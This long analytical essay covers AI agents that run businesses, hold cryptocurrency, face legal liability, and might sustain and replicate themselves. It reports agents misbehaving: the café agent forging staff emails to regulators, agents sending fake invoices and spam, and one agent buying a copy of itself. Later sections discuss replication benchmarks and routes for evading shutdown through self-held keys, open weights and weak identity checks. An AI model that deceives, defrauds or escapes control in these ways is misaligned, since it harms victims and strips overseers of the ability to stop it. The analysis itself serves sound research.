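An Andon Labs agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports revenue of 44,000 kronor (about $4,660) in the first two weeks. That is over $330 a day, two and a half times what Andon Market takes in. Mona made some unusual sales: one customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the two-week total includes these deals, they made up more than a quarter of it, and such sales are unlikely to come in every two weeks. The report doesn't compare revenue with the café's rent, wages and AI costs, so "boomed" describes only the revenue.

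Mona also missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to pay for emergency deliveries. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. It placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. More seriously, it wrote to city regulators in the names of two employees. The café later passed a labour inspection, but a business that forges its staff's emails to officials could lose much more than it would from ordering mistakes. The emails also show that agents can deceive people outside simulations that offer a prize for the highest balance.

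In September 2026 Andon Labs offered the software behind these businesses to outsiders under the name Pion. A user sets a general direction, and a supervising agent called Andonos makes sure the other agents follow it and reports back to the user, who can intervene at any level. The agents have a terminal, email, a phone line, a browser and access to banking. Andon Labs had used Pion for more than a year on its vending machines, shop, café and radio stations, and the businesses running on it were still losing money, according to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026).

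The closest trial to Suleyman's test is another Andon Labs project, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AIs think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. A same-day service for printed funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503, and a business called Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177. Eight of the businesses had made 11 sales between them and lost a total of $1,142, and none of the eight had made a profit. These sums are small, and many human businesses lose money at first, but the results so far are far short of a million dollars.

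### What people still did

The agents made most day-to-day decisions, but people did much more than physical work. Petersson nonetheless describes the businesses as having no human decision-makers.

| Trial | Work that people did |
|---|---|
| Office shop | Restocked the fridge, checked purchases before payment, rewrote the instructions and got the agent out of bad deals |
| Staff marketplace | Supplied the goods and money, and met to exchange them |
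| Andon Market | Signed the lease, got the permits, arranged pay, served customers and corrected breaches of labour rules |
| Stockholm café | Signed the lease, made the coffee and came in early for emergency deliveries |

Relying on people for physical work, such as packing phone cases, doesn't count against an agent's autonomy as long as the business pays for it. Andon Labs charged for this work in at least some cases. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that agents running its seven vending machines could request help with ordering and restocking for a fee.

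Andon Labs stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless the employees watched out for it, according to etailment. If those interventions prevented a fine or a lawsuit, they also saved the shop money. Luna also had what it called a board of advisers at Andon Labs. The shop is therefore not a clean test of an agent working alone, and it lost money even with this help.

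### A weak agent or a bad business

An agent can multiply its money by 22 in a simulated year and still be unable to run a real shop at a profit. This may be because agents are much weaker than the simulation suggests, or because the shop, Andon Market, is a poor business that few people could run profitably.

The accounts largely support the second explanation. A simulated vending machine is charged a daily fee, while Andon Market has to cover San Francisco rent and two salaries. It would have to sell about nine times as much to break even. A better manager might double or triple a gift shop's sales, but a ninefold increase would be hard for anyone to achieve. SFist reports that the founders never expected the shop to be lucrative, and they told Observer that they opened it to find out what agents can and can't handle. The agent did well in Anthropic's office, where costs were low, although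 it needed people's help there too.

Luna's gift shop took in only about $130 a day, even though Bloomberg and several television stations covered it in its first month. Luna charged $48 for Richard Rhodes's book *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which normally sells for $25. It also overstocked candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). By September, a San Francisco reporter found no customers in the shop and nothing useful for sale, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The shop's location and rent don't explain these problems, because Luna was responsible for choosing and pricing the goods.

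The online businesses are also evidence against the agents' ability to run a business. They have no shop rent or shop assistants, and the AIs chose what to sell, but they have hardly sold anything. They may need more time or a larger advertising budget. Still, if rent alone explained Andon Market's poor results, at least a few of the online businesses should be doing noticeably better.

Andon Labs could separate the two explanations by giving a human manager the same premises, staff and $100,000 for five months. If the manager also lost about $80,000, the loss would be due to the business. If she lost $30,000, about $50,000 of Luna's loss would be due to the agent. That result might not hold for other agents, since Luna ran on Sonnet 4.6, which wasn't the strongest model even in April. A cheaper test would put an agent in charge of a shop that already makes money and see whether it stays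 profitable.

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that soon after the opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, and they were right. Luna didn't choose the street or sign the lease, so it isn't responsible for the rent. But it knew the rent, so the forecast was still its mistake. An agent that had to support itself from its earnings would need to recognise when a shop can't cover its costs.

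## Whether an agent can own money and answer for debts

Luna could spend the $100,000 budget of its San Francisco shop, but the founders of Andon Labs signed the lease. If the rent goes unpaid, the landlord can pursue whoever signed, and that isn't Luna. Control is the practical ability to move money. Title means that the law counts the money as yours. Liability means that a court can make you pay when something goes wrong. People often have one without the others:

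| Who | Controls the money | Has title to it | Liable for debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund manager | Yes | No | Usually only for misconduct |
| Small child with savings | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Guarantor of a friend's loan | No | No | Yes, if the friend doesn't pay |
| Thief | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI agent with a capped wallet | Up to the cap | No | No |

Of the three, accumulating value requires only control, but control without title is insecure. The owner can withdraw control at any time, and if the owner goes bankrupt, creditors can take the money no matter how well the agent has managed it.

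Being liable for its debts lets a business get credit. A supplier ships goods before payment because it can sue a buyer who doesn't pay. An agent that nobody can sue has to pay in advance or buy on its principal's credit.

### Cards, keys and payment by the request

In the simplest arrangement, an agent spends from its owner's account. The owner orders a separate card number and sets a limit of, say, $200 a week. When the agent enters the number at a checkout, the bank declines the purchase if it exceeds the limit and otherwise approves it and bills the owner. The owner can cancel the card, and the bank can often reverse a mistaken payment.

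Coinbase for Agents, which the exchange launched in June 2026, applies this idea to trading. A user connects an existing Coinbase account to an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT and sets spending limits (Riley, 2026, *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*). The agent trades either from the main balance or from an isolated portfolio, where it can't see the user's other holdings. The user can ask for a single recommendation, order one trade a day for a week, or give the agent an investment idea to pursue on its own. The exchange Gemini had opened its trading accounts to AI models in April, according to the OECD's *Gemini Launches AI-Driven Agentic Trading on Crypto Exchange* (2026).

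A cryptocurrency wallet replaces the bank's permission with a secret number. The wallet's software creates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key, and derives an address from the public one. To make a payment, it uses the private key to sign a message that names the recipient and the amount. Computers across the network check the signature and add the payment to a shared public ledger, the blockchain. They don't check who or what signed. Control of the money therefore depends on who can use the private key:

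| Where the private key is | Who can move the money |
|---|---|
| With the company that provides the wallet | The agent, within rules that the company enforces |
| With the owner, who signs each payment | The owner |
| In a file that the agent can read | The agent, and anyone who copies the file |
| Split among several holders | Only enough of them acting together |
| In sealed hardware that even its operator can't read | The software running inside it |

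Coinbase's Agentic Wallets, launched in February 2026, belong in the first row. Coinbase keeps the keys in its secure hardware, where the model can't read them, and the owner caps spending per session and per transaction. The agent can spend without asking, but only as long as Coinbase and the owner allow it.

Researchers at IC3, an academic group that studies cryptocurrencies, make the same point about agent wallets in general. A report on the website of the exchange MEXC quotes them as saying that AI systems "do not become more intelligent by possessing a wallet", and adds that people can still change the agent's rules or shut down its servers. It also mentions an agent wallet from MetaMask and separate agent accounts at the broker Robinhood, both of which keep the agent within limits people set.

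x402, a protocol that Coinbase originated, lets an agent pay for each request it makes to a website without anyone filling in a checkout page or approving the payment. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes the steps. The agent asks for something, such as a page of market data, and the server replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The agent then repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, sends the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee.

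x402 payments suit purchases too small for a card. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* describes the average x402 payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals, $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions, give an average of about 14 cents. A card fee with a fixed charge of 30 cents would exceed either amount.

### How much agents really pay and trade

The 50 million transactions in Coinbase's announcement were x402 payments. Producing a high count of these payments costs little, because the facilitator pays the fees and anyone can send payments to themselves.

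*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined every payment made with the x402 protocol on Base, its main blockchain, over 280 days ending in June 2026. The study found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million in total, and calculated that making the same number of payments would cost about $356,000 in network fees.

The usual signs of fake trading are little help here because genuine agents also make tiny, identical payments at all hours, and honest wallet companies also fund thousands of wallets from one account. Ling and colleagues instead checked whether money reached anyone outside the group of linked wallets it came from. About 85% of the payments stayed within a single wallet or linked group. At most $20.3 million could be independent trade, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service listed in the protocol's catalogue. The first figure is more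 than a hundred times the second, so the study is much more useful for ruling out a large agent economy than for measuring a small one.

Sellers haven't earned much either. Of the 811 recipients named in the catalogue's Base listings, 624 had received a payment, and their median lifetime revenue was $3.96.

Hodge, writing for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, tried to separate agents from ordinary scripts. He removed self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which reduced the $52.7 million that had passed through x402 since May 2025 to $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that remainder, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents. He puts agents' current payments at $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which matches only the stricter of his two tests. That test requires varied prices, sustained activity, and either several sellers or an entry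 in a public register of agents, so it misses an agent that keeps buying one service at one price.

Even so, the sums are tiny. Andon Market took in about $4,000 a month and lost money. All the agents that Hodge's strict test identifies spend about $4,000 to $12,000 a month.

Unadjusted figures can be much higher. For one 30-day period, a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* gives a reported volume of $24 million, compared with $3 million visible on the blockchain and $1.6 million after an analyst removed trades that people appeared to make with themselves. The publisher invests in cryptocurrency companies, so it had little reason to understate the volume.

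None of these figures includes trades that agents make through ordinary exchange accounts. Blockchain records can't show who is trading there, and Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) found in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, a study of crypto investment agents, that the records can't fully show this for agents with public wallets either. They started with more than 1,900 AI-branded projects, most of which supplied infrastructure such as computing networks, and chose ten investment agents for close study, selected for variety rather than as a representative sample. Only three traded with pooled funds. Two followed passive strategies, and five gave advice or simulated trades.

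Four of the ten had public wallet addresses, but Yu and colleagues couldn't establish whether software or a person had started the transactions, so wallet activity alone is weak evidence of autonomous trading. The study didn't test most of the 1,900 projects, so it doesn't show that most of them lack autonomous trading. Two of the study's authors work for Pantera Capital, which invests in cryptocurrency. The developers they interviewed were not much more encouraging about autonomous trading. The team behind ElizaOS, a leading framework for such agents, said that language models can't trade well without human insight.

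The market value of an agent's token is even weaker evidence of what the agent controls. Tokens linked to an agent called Axelrod were once worth $22.7 million in total, but its treasury never held more than $2,244. As of February 2026, the treasuries of 11 projects were up $34.3 million in total, mostly in unrealized gains, while buyers of their tokens were down $191.7 million. Truth Terminal, the chatbot with the donated fortune, was an exception in which token holders gained overall and the treasury lost money.

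### Who owes the money now

In most places the law treats an AI agent as property or a tool, and the person or company it acts for answers for what it does. In the best-known case, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a man in November 2022, after his grandmother had died, that he could book at full price and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The advice was wrong, and the airline refused to pay. According to D’Souza, the airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal member said this treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", called the argument "remarkable", and ordered the airline to pay.

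The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning fits how the law usually treats software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted since 1999, allows software to form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms.

Suppose the phone-case shop's agent has $50,000 in a wallet. It orders 10,000 cases in the shop's design for $80,000, with payment due from sales revenue 60 days after delivery. The phone sells poorly, the agent cancels, and the factory can sell the finished cases for only $10,000. The factory has lost $70,000, which is $20,000 more than the wallet holds.

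Under present law, the company that owns the shop almost certainly owes the full $70,000, because the agent ordered in its name and with its permission. The size of the wallet doesn't matter, and the factory doesn't need to know who holds the key. If the company has few assets, the factory may collect less, as it might from any small firm.

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Air Canada's argument would therefore fail in California, though a claimant would still have to prove the rest of the case.

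It is difficult to hold anyone responsible for an agent's debts when the agent has no identifiable owner. Wu (2026) notes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that existing rules can assign responsibility to a company that deploys an agent, but are hard to apply when an anonymous developer runs one on decentralised infrastructure. A factory owed money by such an agent might win a judgment but have no identifiable party to collect from.

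A company could also own the money and owe the debts while software makes its decisions. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has proposed that a person form a limited liability company, write an agreement that binds the company to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw as its last member. It is doubtful that courts would accept a company with no members, and many states dissolve one that stays without members for long.

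A more conventional version keeps a human owner who promises not to interfere. This gives the agent weaker control, because the owner could break the promise and empty the account before the dispute. In either version, the factory that sold the phone cases can claim the $50,000 but loses the other $20,000, unless somebody guaranteed the debt or a court holds the people behind the company liable.

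### State laws against AI personhood

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and owe duties in its own name. Companies qualify, so consciousness is not a requirement. American legislators have nonetheless started to rule out personhood for AI, often in bills that also declare that AI is not conscious.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws denying AI legal personhood in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law in court, and the case was still pending in June 2026. Tennessee joined these states in April with an act that excludes AI from the definition of "person" in the state's code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy and the law firm Orrick.

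Other attempts have stalled. Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after 21 April. By June the sponsor, Cody Maynard, hoped to bring back new versions of some of his ideas, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

Ohio's bill goes beyond a definition and would bar AI systems from owning property, bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business, according to Strohacker's (2025) *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*. This would also block the company shell. But the bill was still in committee on 9 November 2026, with a mid-December deadline. The committee's chairman, Thad Claggett, sponsored the bill but said that none of the AI bills before him was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*.

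These laws have changed little in practice so far, since the phone-case company would owe the factory the same $70,000 in Tennessee as in a state with no such law. They mainly prevent a court from recognising AI personhood later. The Regulatory Review objects that none of them expires or provides for a scientific review, and suggests requiring legislators to renew them after ten years.

### Money that nobody can freeze

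In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2026) worry less about who legally owns a wallet than about whether anyone could stop an agent from using it. A bank can identify its customer, halt a transfer and freeze an account, but a blockchain has no such intermediary. Payments on it are normally final, and an address doesn't reveal its holder's name.

They describe three resulting dangers. People may be unable to stop or undo an agent's harmful payments. They may be unable to tell which agent made the payments, or whether an agent was involved at all. An agent could also recruit accomplices with a smart contract, a blockchain program that pays automatically when a condition is met, so nobody has to trust the agent to pay. In the main example, someone tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and it launches a pyramid scheme that keeps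 taking victims' money even after someone switches the agent off.

Their argument implies that the factory in the broken supply contract may see the $50,000 on the public ledger but be unable to collect it. If the agent alone controls the key, there is no bank to receive a court order.

Marino and Juels concede that these properties have limits. An agent usually has to use an exchange to turn its coins into dollars, and the exchange can ask who the customer is. The issuers of the biggest stablecoins, which are digital coins tied to a currency such as the dollar, can also freeze them. This matters a great deal for current agents. Hodge found that 99.6% of x402 value moved in USDC, a stablecoin whose issuer can freeze it. The factory could ask a court to order a freeze, but it would have to get the order before the agent swapped the USDC for a coin without an issuer.

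They recommend safeguards including spending limits, keys that need several signatures, and human approval for unusual payments. A limit of $5,000 a day would give the factory up to ten days before the wallet was empty. But it wouldn't have prevented the loss, because the agent promised $80,000 without spending anything. Limits therefore have to cover the contracts an agent signs as well as the payments it makes.

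### Giving the agent standing

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argues mainly on safety grounds that capable AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue. Salib and Goldstein are concerned with future systems that pursue long-term goals of their own, which may conflict with people's goals. People would have reason to switch such a system off or retrain it, and the system, expecting this, would have reason to attack first. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. A promise alone doesn't solve this, because neither side can rely on the other to keep it.

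Enforceable contracts would let people and AIs start with small trades that benefit both. Each trade would make future trade more worth protecting, until either side would lose more in trade by attacking than it could gain. Property rights are also necessary, because an AI gains nothing from a trade if people can take back the payment.

If the phone-case agent had such rights, it would owe the $70,000 itself. Its owner couldn't empty the wallet in advance, since the money would belong to the agent, but the factory would still be $20,000 short. A cautious factory would check the balance and refuse an order that large. On these terms, the factory loses seven-eighths of the price when an order falls through, so $50,000 covers an order of about $57,000 at most, and only if the money is locked up until the agent pays. The rights would let the agent trade in its own name, but on a smaller scale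 than it could in its principal's name. The safety argument is also weaker here, because it assumes independent long-term goals that today's agents haven't shown.

D'Souza's reason for giving AI standing is commercial. An agent that is perfectly loyal to its owner will always take the owner's side, so other people can trust it only as far as they trust the owner. He points out that people trust a salesperson who talks them out of an unnecessary purchase, because she is protecting a reputation that she will take to her next job. An AI principal would also have a reputation to protect, and would answer to customers, employees and investors instead of a single owner.

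This explains why the factory might prefer to deal with an AI that had kept a hundred earlier contracts. But a name works as security only if its holder can't easily discard it. A person who goes bankrupt is still the same person afterwards, whereas software can open a new wallet under a new address in seconds. Hodge notes that registers of agents exist, but that registration is voluntary, most participants don't register, and nobody verifies claims of ownership. An AI with standing would need an identity it couldn't abandon to escape its debts.

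The Air Canada case also supports D'Souza less than he suggests. He uses it to show that the chatbot's word was worth nothing by itself, but the customer was paid because the chatbot had no legal status of its own. If it had been a separate legal person with no money, the customer would have won a claim against software that couldn't pay.

### Standing as an escape for owners

Many legislators fear that companies will blame AI for accidents. Maynard told Public Radio Tulsa that a company running self-driving cars might blame the car for a crash, and that denying AI personhood would keep companies from shifting responsibility this way (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026).

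The danger is greatest when the owner keeps the profit but not the debts. An owner might put $50,000 into a legally separate agent and have it place large orders like the one for phone cases. If half of the orders make $60,000 and half lose $70,000, they lose an average of $5,000 each, so nobody should place them. But the owner can lose only the $50,000 in the agent. With a fresh $50,000 behind each order, the owner gains an average of $5,000 per order, and the factories lose an average of $10,000.

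Denying personhood to AI doesn't remove this incentive, because the owner could put the same agent and $50,000 into an ordinary limited company. Lawmakers have long dealt with that problem by requiring insurance and minimum capital, and by letting courts hold the people behind a sham company responsible. Those remedies would also work for an agent with personhood, if someone could find the people behind it.

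Requiring the agent to hold $70,000 before it places such an order would protect the factory and make the bet unprofitable for the owner. It would also slow the agent down, because money held as security can't be spent on stock or advertising. An agent that answered for its own debts would therefore have less to reinvest than one whose principal answered for them.

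## Agents that pay for their own running and spread

Every agent discussed so far has somebody who covers its costs when its earnings fall short. In the strongest version of the next tier, an agent would be self-sustaining, meaning that it pays all its running costs from its own earnings. If it also had no owner and could pay for copies of itself, it could keep going whether or not anyone still wanted it to.

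Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels on the way there. At Level 1, a sponsor supplies the accounts and the computing. At Level 2, the agent covers its own costs, but whoever hosts it can still switch it off. A Level 3 agent can start copies on other machines, so closing one leaves the rest running. A Level 4 agent also revises its own methods when prices or platform rules change. The threshold for Level 2 is

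E[*R*] ≥ *C*(model) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(fees) + *C*(retries)

where E[*R*] is the expected revenue over a chosen period and the costs cover model calls, outside tools, servers, payment fees and work wasted on failures. The formula has no term for human checking, although an unchecked agent would still lose money to refunds and lost customers.

### The argument that such agents will spread

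The argument has four premises:

1. Some agents will earn more than they spend.
2. Those agents will keep running, because they don't need anyone else's money.
3. Some of them will spend their surplus on copies.
4. The copies will differ and compete, and the best earners will make the most copies, so the whole population will get better at earning.

The last premise applies natural selection to software. A copy could start with its parent's notes and pass them on with its own additions, so improvements wouldn't have to arise by chance the way genetic mutations do.

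The argument holds even if models get no smarter and no agent wants to survive. A developer could tell an agent to start a copy of itself whenever its balance passes $500. It also holds if nearly all developers leave that instruction out, because agents without it produce no copies and soon make up a small share of the total.

### Agents that were supposed to earn their keep

In February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen announced Automaton, which he described as the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* explains the project's rules. The agent starts with a cryptocurrency wallet, which has to pay for its servers and computing. It can build products, launch websites and sell services. The agent stops if its wallet reaches zero, and if it makes enough profit, it can start a copy of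 itself and fund the copy's wallet. An agent that ran for a year under these rules would be self-sustaining, but Pplware gives no earnings for any Automaton.

Projects that do publish figures have earned almost nothing. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven leading models that each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. Together they spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on model calls. If each had paid for its model calls from its $300, the average agent would have run out of money in about two days. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the time, one for more than 40 hours straight, which kept the model bill lower.

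In November, the South Korean news site OhmyNews reported on a developer called Vechen, who told several models that their owner had died and that they needed nobody's permission. By his account, Gemini 4 Neon checked the bank balance and when its AI subscription would run out, opened a cryptocurrency wallet, and sent about 40 subagents to enter online contests for AIs, where they won about $5 in 30 hours. The agent still relied on a subscription that somebody else had bought, although Vechen concluded that the model no longer needed humans. At the average rate of Bottleneck Labs' agents, 30 hours of model calls would cost about $167. Vechen's agent also ran on software he had designed to let agents schedule their own work and rewrite their own code, so the initiative didn't come from the model alone.

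Agents on the iLands platform look for paid work to cover their token budgets. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, Bronsdon (2026) describes buying an essay from one of them after seeing a philosopher's post about its email. That sale depended on novelty, and few people seem likely to pay for a second essay.

Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the public log of an agent that had 60 days to turn $100 into $10,000 of revenue. The agent sells a $39 guide to running an agent like itself. By the end of day 2 it had made no sales and had found another AI with a similar product and no revenue after about 200 days. The log shows no spending, although the agent works several sessions a day, so somebody else must be paying for the model.

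A wider count gives a similar result. On 2 December 2026, AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* listed 96,056 services for agents with measured use. Calls to these services over 30 days were worth $74,931 at list price, an average of 78 cents per service. Actual receipts may have been lower.

The most encouraging earnings figure comes from Qu and colleagues, who cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention a model that costs about $1 an hour to run. At that price, a week of continuous work would cost about $168, leaving about $32. But nobody reported the blogging agent's actual running cost, and a website that pays for posts could stop paying for so many.

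None of these accounts shows a surplus after the full running cost. They are still weak evidence that no agent will ever earn one, because the trials were short and model prices are falling fast. The accounts may also be unrepresentative, since people publish experiments that make a good story, and the owner of an agent that made a profit of $50 a month would have good reason to keep its methods private.

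### Competition from other agents

If competition among agents that rent the same model pushes the price of their work down to its cost, each earns just enough to keep running. None can pay for a copy of itself, and an agent without savings may have to shut down after a month in which it earns less than it spends.

Qu and colleagues reply that an agent only has to be profitable in a narrow field, or some of the time. This is a good answer to the claim that no agent could support itself, but it is a much weaker reason to think such agents would spread, since a narrow field soon fills up with copies.

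An agent without an owner would also have to compete with agents that have one. Suppose a job costs any agent $130 to do, and owned agents charge $135 for it. If clients want a 10% discount to deal with a seller nobody can sue, the ownerless agent gets $121.50 and loses $8.50 per job.

The ownerless agent's one advantage is that it has no owner to pay. If owners insisted on $20 of profit per job, the price would be $150, and the ownerless agent would get $135 after the discount and make $5. It therefore does best where owners take a large profit, which they can't do in a crowded market, and where clients don't much care whom they hire. Clients might not care if, as with some code, they can test the work immediately.

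### Who could switch it off

Most agents rent their model from a company that can close the account. According to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin pointed out that Automaton, a supposedly sovereign agent, depends on models run by highly centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He also disliked Automaton's aim, because he thinks it is bad for the world to put more distance between AI systems and the people who could correct them.

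A model provider may have little reason to turn away a customer who pays and breaks no rules, and may not realise that no person is behind the account. But if it decided to ban such agents, it could stop every copy that used its models at about the same time.

An agent could run on a model with downloadable weights, which no company can withdraw once people have copies. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, found that two recent models of this kind performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the lag is the same for other software work, and time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, an ownerless agent would have between a quarter and a half of the time horizon of rivals on the best closed models. It could still do simple jobs, but its rivals could do them too. It would also need to rent a computer to run the model,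 so the hosting company could still switch it off.

Hosting companies, banks and exchanges often check their customers' identities. The agent behind Running Unattended needed a human to set up the accounts that an AI can't legally open. But Marino and Juels note that some exchanges enforce identity checks poorly. An agent that kept its own cryptocurrency keys and dealt only with other cryptocurrency users might never face an identity check.

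Identity checks may restrict an agent's income more than its spending, because some sellers of computing and model access accept cryptocurrency, while most people who pay for work want to pay in ordinary money. An agent could ask a person to open an account for it, but that person could empty the account and would in practice be close to an owner.

### The IC3 survey

IC3, the academic group that also studied crypto investment agents, published *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey of AI and cryptocurrency, on 8 June 2026. Coin Insider's *IC3 Says Crypto Cannot Solve AI Trust Alone* reports that the survey rejects claims that blockchains can make AI agents fully autonomous. The survey also warns of "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents", which it defines as autonomous agents that cannot be shut down. The two positions are compatible because a wallet can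 make an agent harder to stop without making it more capable.

Allen and colleagues describe two ways such an agent could arise. Someone could release one on purpose, possibly with malicious intent, or an agent built to provide a service could escape its restrictions and copy itself. They ask how anyone would detect and stop such an agent on decentralised infrastructure, where no single party has the authority to intervene. They also ask who would be held legally responsible if the agent had no operator.

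Their definition doesn't require the agent to earn anything. An agent with $1 million in donated cryptocurrency, its own keys and copies in several countries might be very hard to stop until the money ran out. One that earned $1 million through a Coinbase-controlled wallet would be self-sustaining but easy to stop.

Allen and colleagues conclude that the necessary abilities are emerging quickly. Existing models have made working copies of themselves on the same machine, but doing so on outside infrastructure "remains out of reach", according to the survey. That judgement relies on tests from 2025.

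### What evaluators have found

Those tests were the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, which divides replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money and computing power, getting a copy to run on new machines, and keeping it running. Marino and Juels note that METR's early replication evaluations also covered part of this, including whether a model could set up a Bitcoin wallet.

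RepliBench tested seven models on 20 kinds of task. For 15 of these, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions, the same was true for nine. Models were good at buying computing power and handling cryptocurrency, but they struggled to keep copies running reliably and failed the identity check completely. The institute expected better image generators to improve results on the identity check.

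The pattern was similar in the third quarter of 2025. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the best models did well at the early stages, such as obtaining money, and worse at the later ones. It adds that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean a model could replicate in the real world, or would try to without being told. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found no evidence of harmful or spontaneous behaviour of this kind.

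*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026, reports tests in which models broke into computers and copied themselves. It warns that even people with few resources may soon be able to release self-replicating agents. An agent that runs on stolen computing power also avoids much of the cost in Qu and colleagues' formula, since its victims pay for the electricity and hardware.

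In October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "Speculative" because the two studies it assessed had conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication. It covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it doesn't show what the models in the May tests, or any newer ones, can do.

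An agent can more easily pay for a server to run a copy on than break into one. In February 2026, an agent called Molty21 rented a server and bought model access with Bitcoin to start a second agent, AuTomek, according to Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d'un agent IA OpenClaw*. AuTomek then worked in marketing for the wallet company Alby. Molty21's developer had provided the wallet, and Cryptoast mentions no earnings by either agent. An agent can therefore buy a copy of itself, or something close to one, long before it can pay for one from its own earnings.

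### How fast the copies would multiply

Suppose an agent has a monthly surplus of *s* dollars, and starting a copy costs *k* dollars, including money to run it at first. The agent can afford one copy after *k*/*s* months. If the copy earns as much as the original, each can afford another *k*/*s* months later, so the number of agents doubles about every *k*/*s* months. With a monthly surplus of $100 and a cost of $300, the number doubles every three months, so one agent becomes 16 in a year and 256 in two years.

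That assumes an unlimited supply of work. If the agents compete for the same jobs, each new copy lowers what the others earn. Suppose every additional agent reduces each agent's monthly surplus by $2:

| Agents | Monthly surplus of each | Months to save for a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 3 |
| 16 | $70 | 4.3 |
| 32 | $38 | 7.9 |
| 50 | $2 | 150 |
| 51 | $0 | Never |

Growth stops at 51 agents, when each one just breaks even. A single owner who collected the whole surplus would stop at 25, when the group makes $1,300 a month, because more copies would not increase the total. Independent agents would keep copying themselves past that point because each considers only its own balance.

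Companies and governments will also shut some agents down. Qu and colleagues argue that a family of agents persists if it starts copies faster than others can remove them. In the example without crowding, an agent makes one copy every three months, so the family grows only if agents survive more than three months on average. Crowding makes this harder. If agents last five months on average, each needs a surplus of $60 a month to replace itself, and the population settles at 21 instead of 51.

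Illegal income could change these numbers greatly. An agent that made $300 a month from fraud could afford a copy every month, so it would need to survive for only one month on average. But victims, payment companies and the police would try to stop it. In this example, fraud helps the agents spread only if the authorities shut them down less than three times as quickly as they would without the fraud.

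Qu and colleagues worry that even an agent built for honest work could drift into crime if crime paid better. Bottleneck Labs saw something like this within three days. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done, after email providers had blocked its messages. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent so much spam that one recipient complained publicly. Neither model made any money, but Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately, so it's unclear whether anyone would have paid. Both models attracted attention quickly, which would be a problem for an agent that needs to last a month.

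### Whether the copies would evolve

Copies could differ in their notes, instructions and the models they use, which is enough variation for selection to act on, though it would probably act slowly. If a copy costs $50, each agent would need a surplus of $100 a day to copy itself every 12 hours, far more than any of the agents above has earned. If a generation takes three months, a developer may well release a better model in that time, and every agent could switch to it, however badly its ancestors had done.

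Luck would also weaken selection for better agents. An agent that happened to find a generous client could afford more copies of itself than a better agent that didn't, and those copies would inherit its mediocre methods. Small advantages would show up only across many agents and many generations, but crowding might limit the population to a few dozen.

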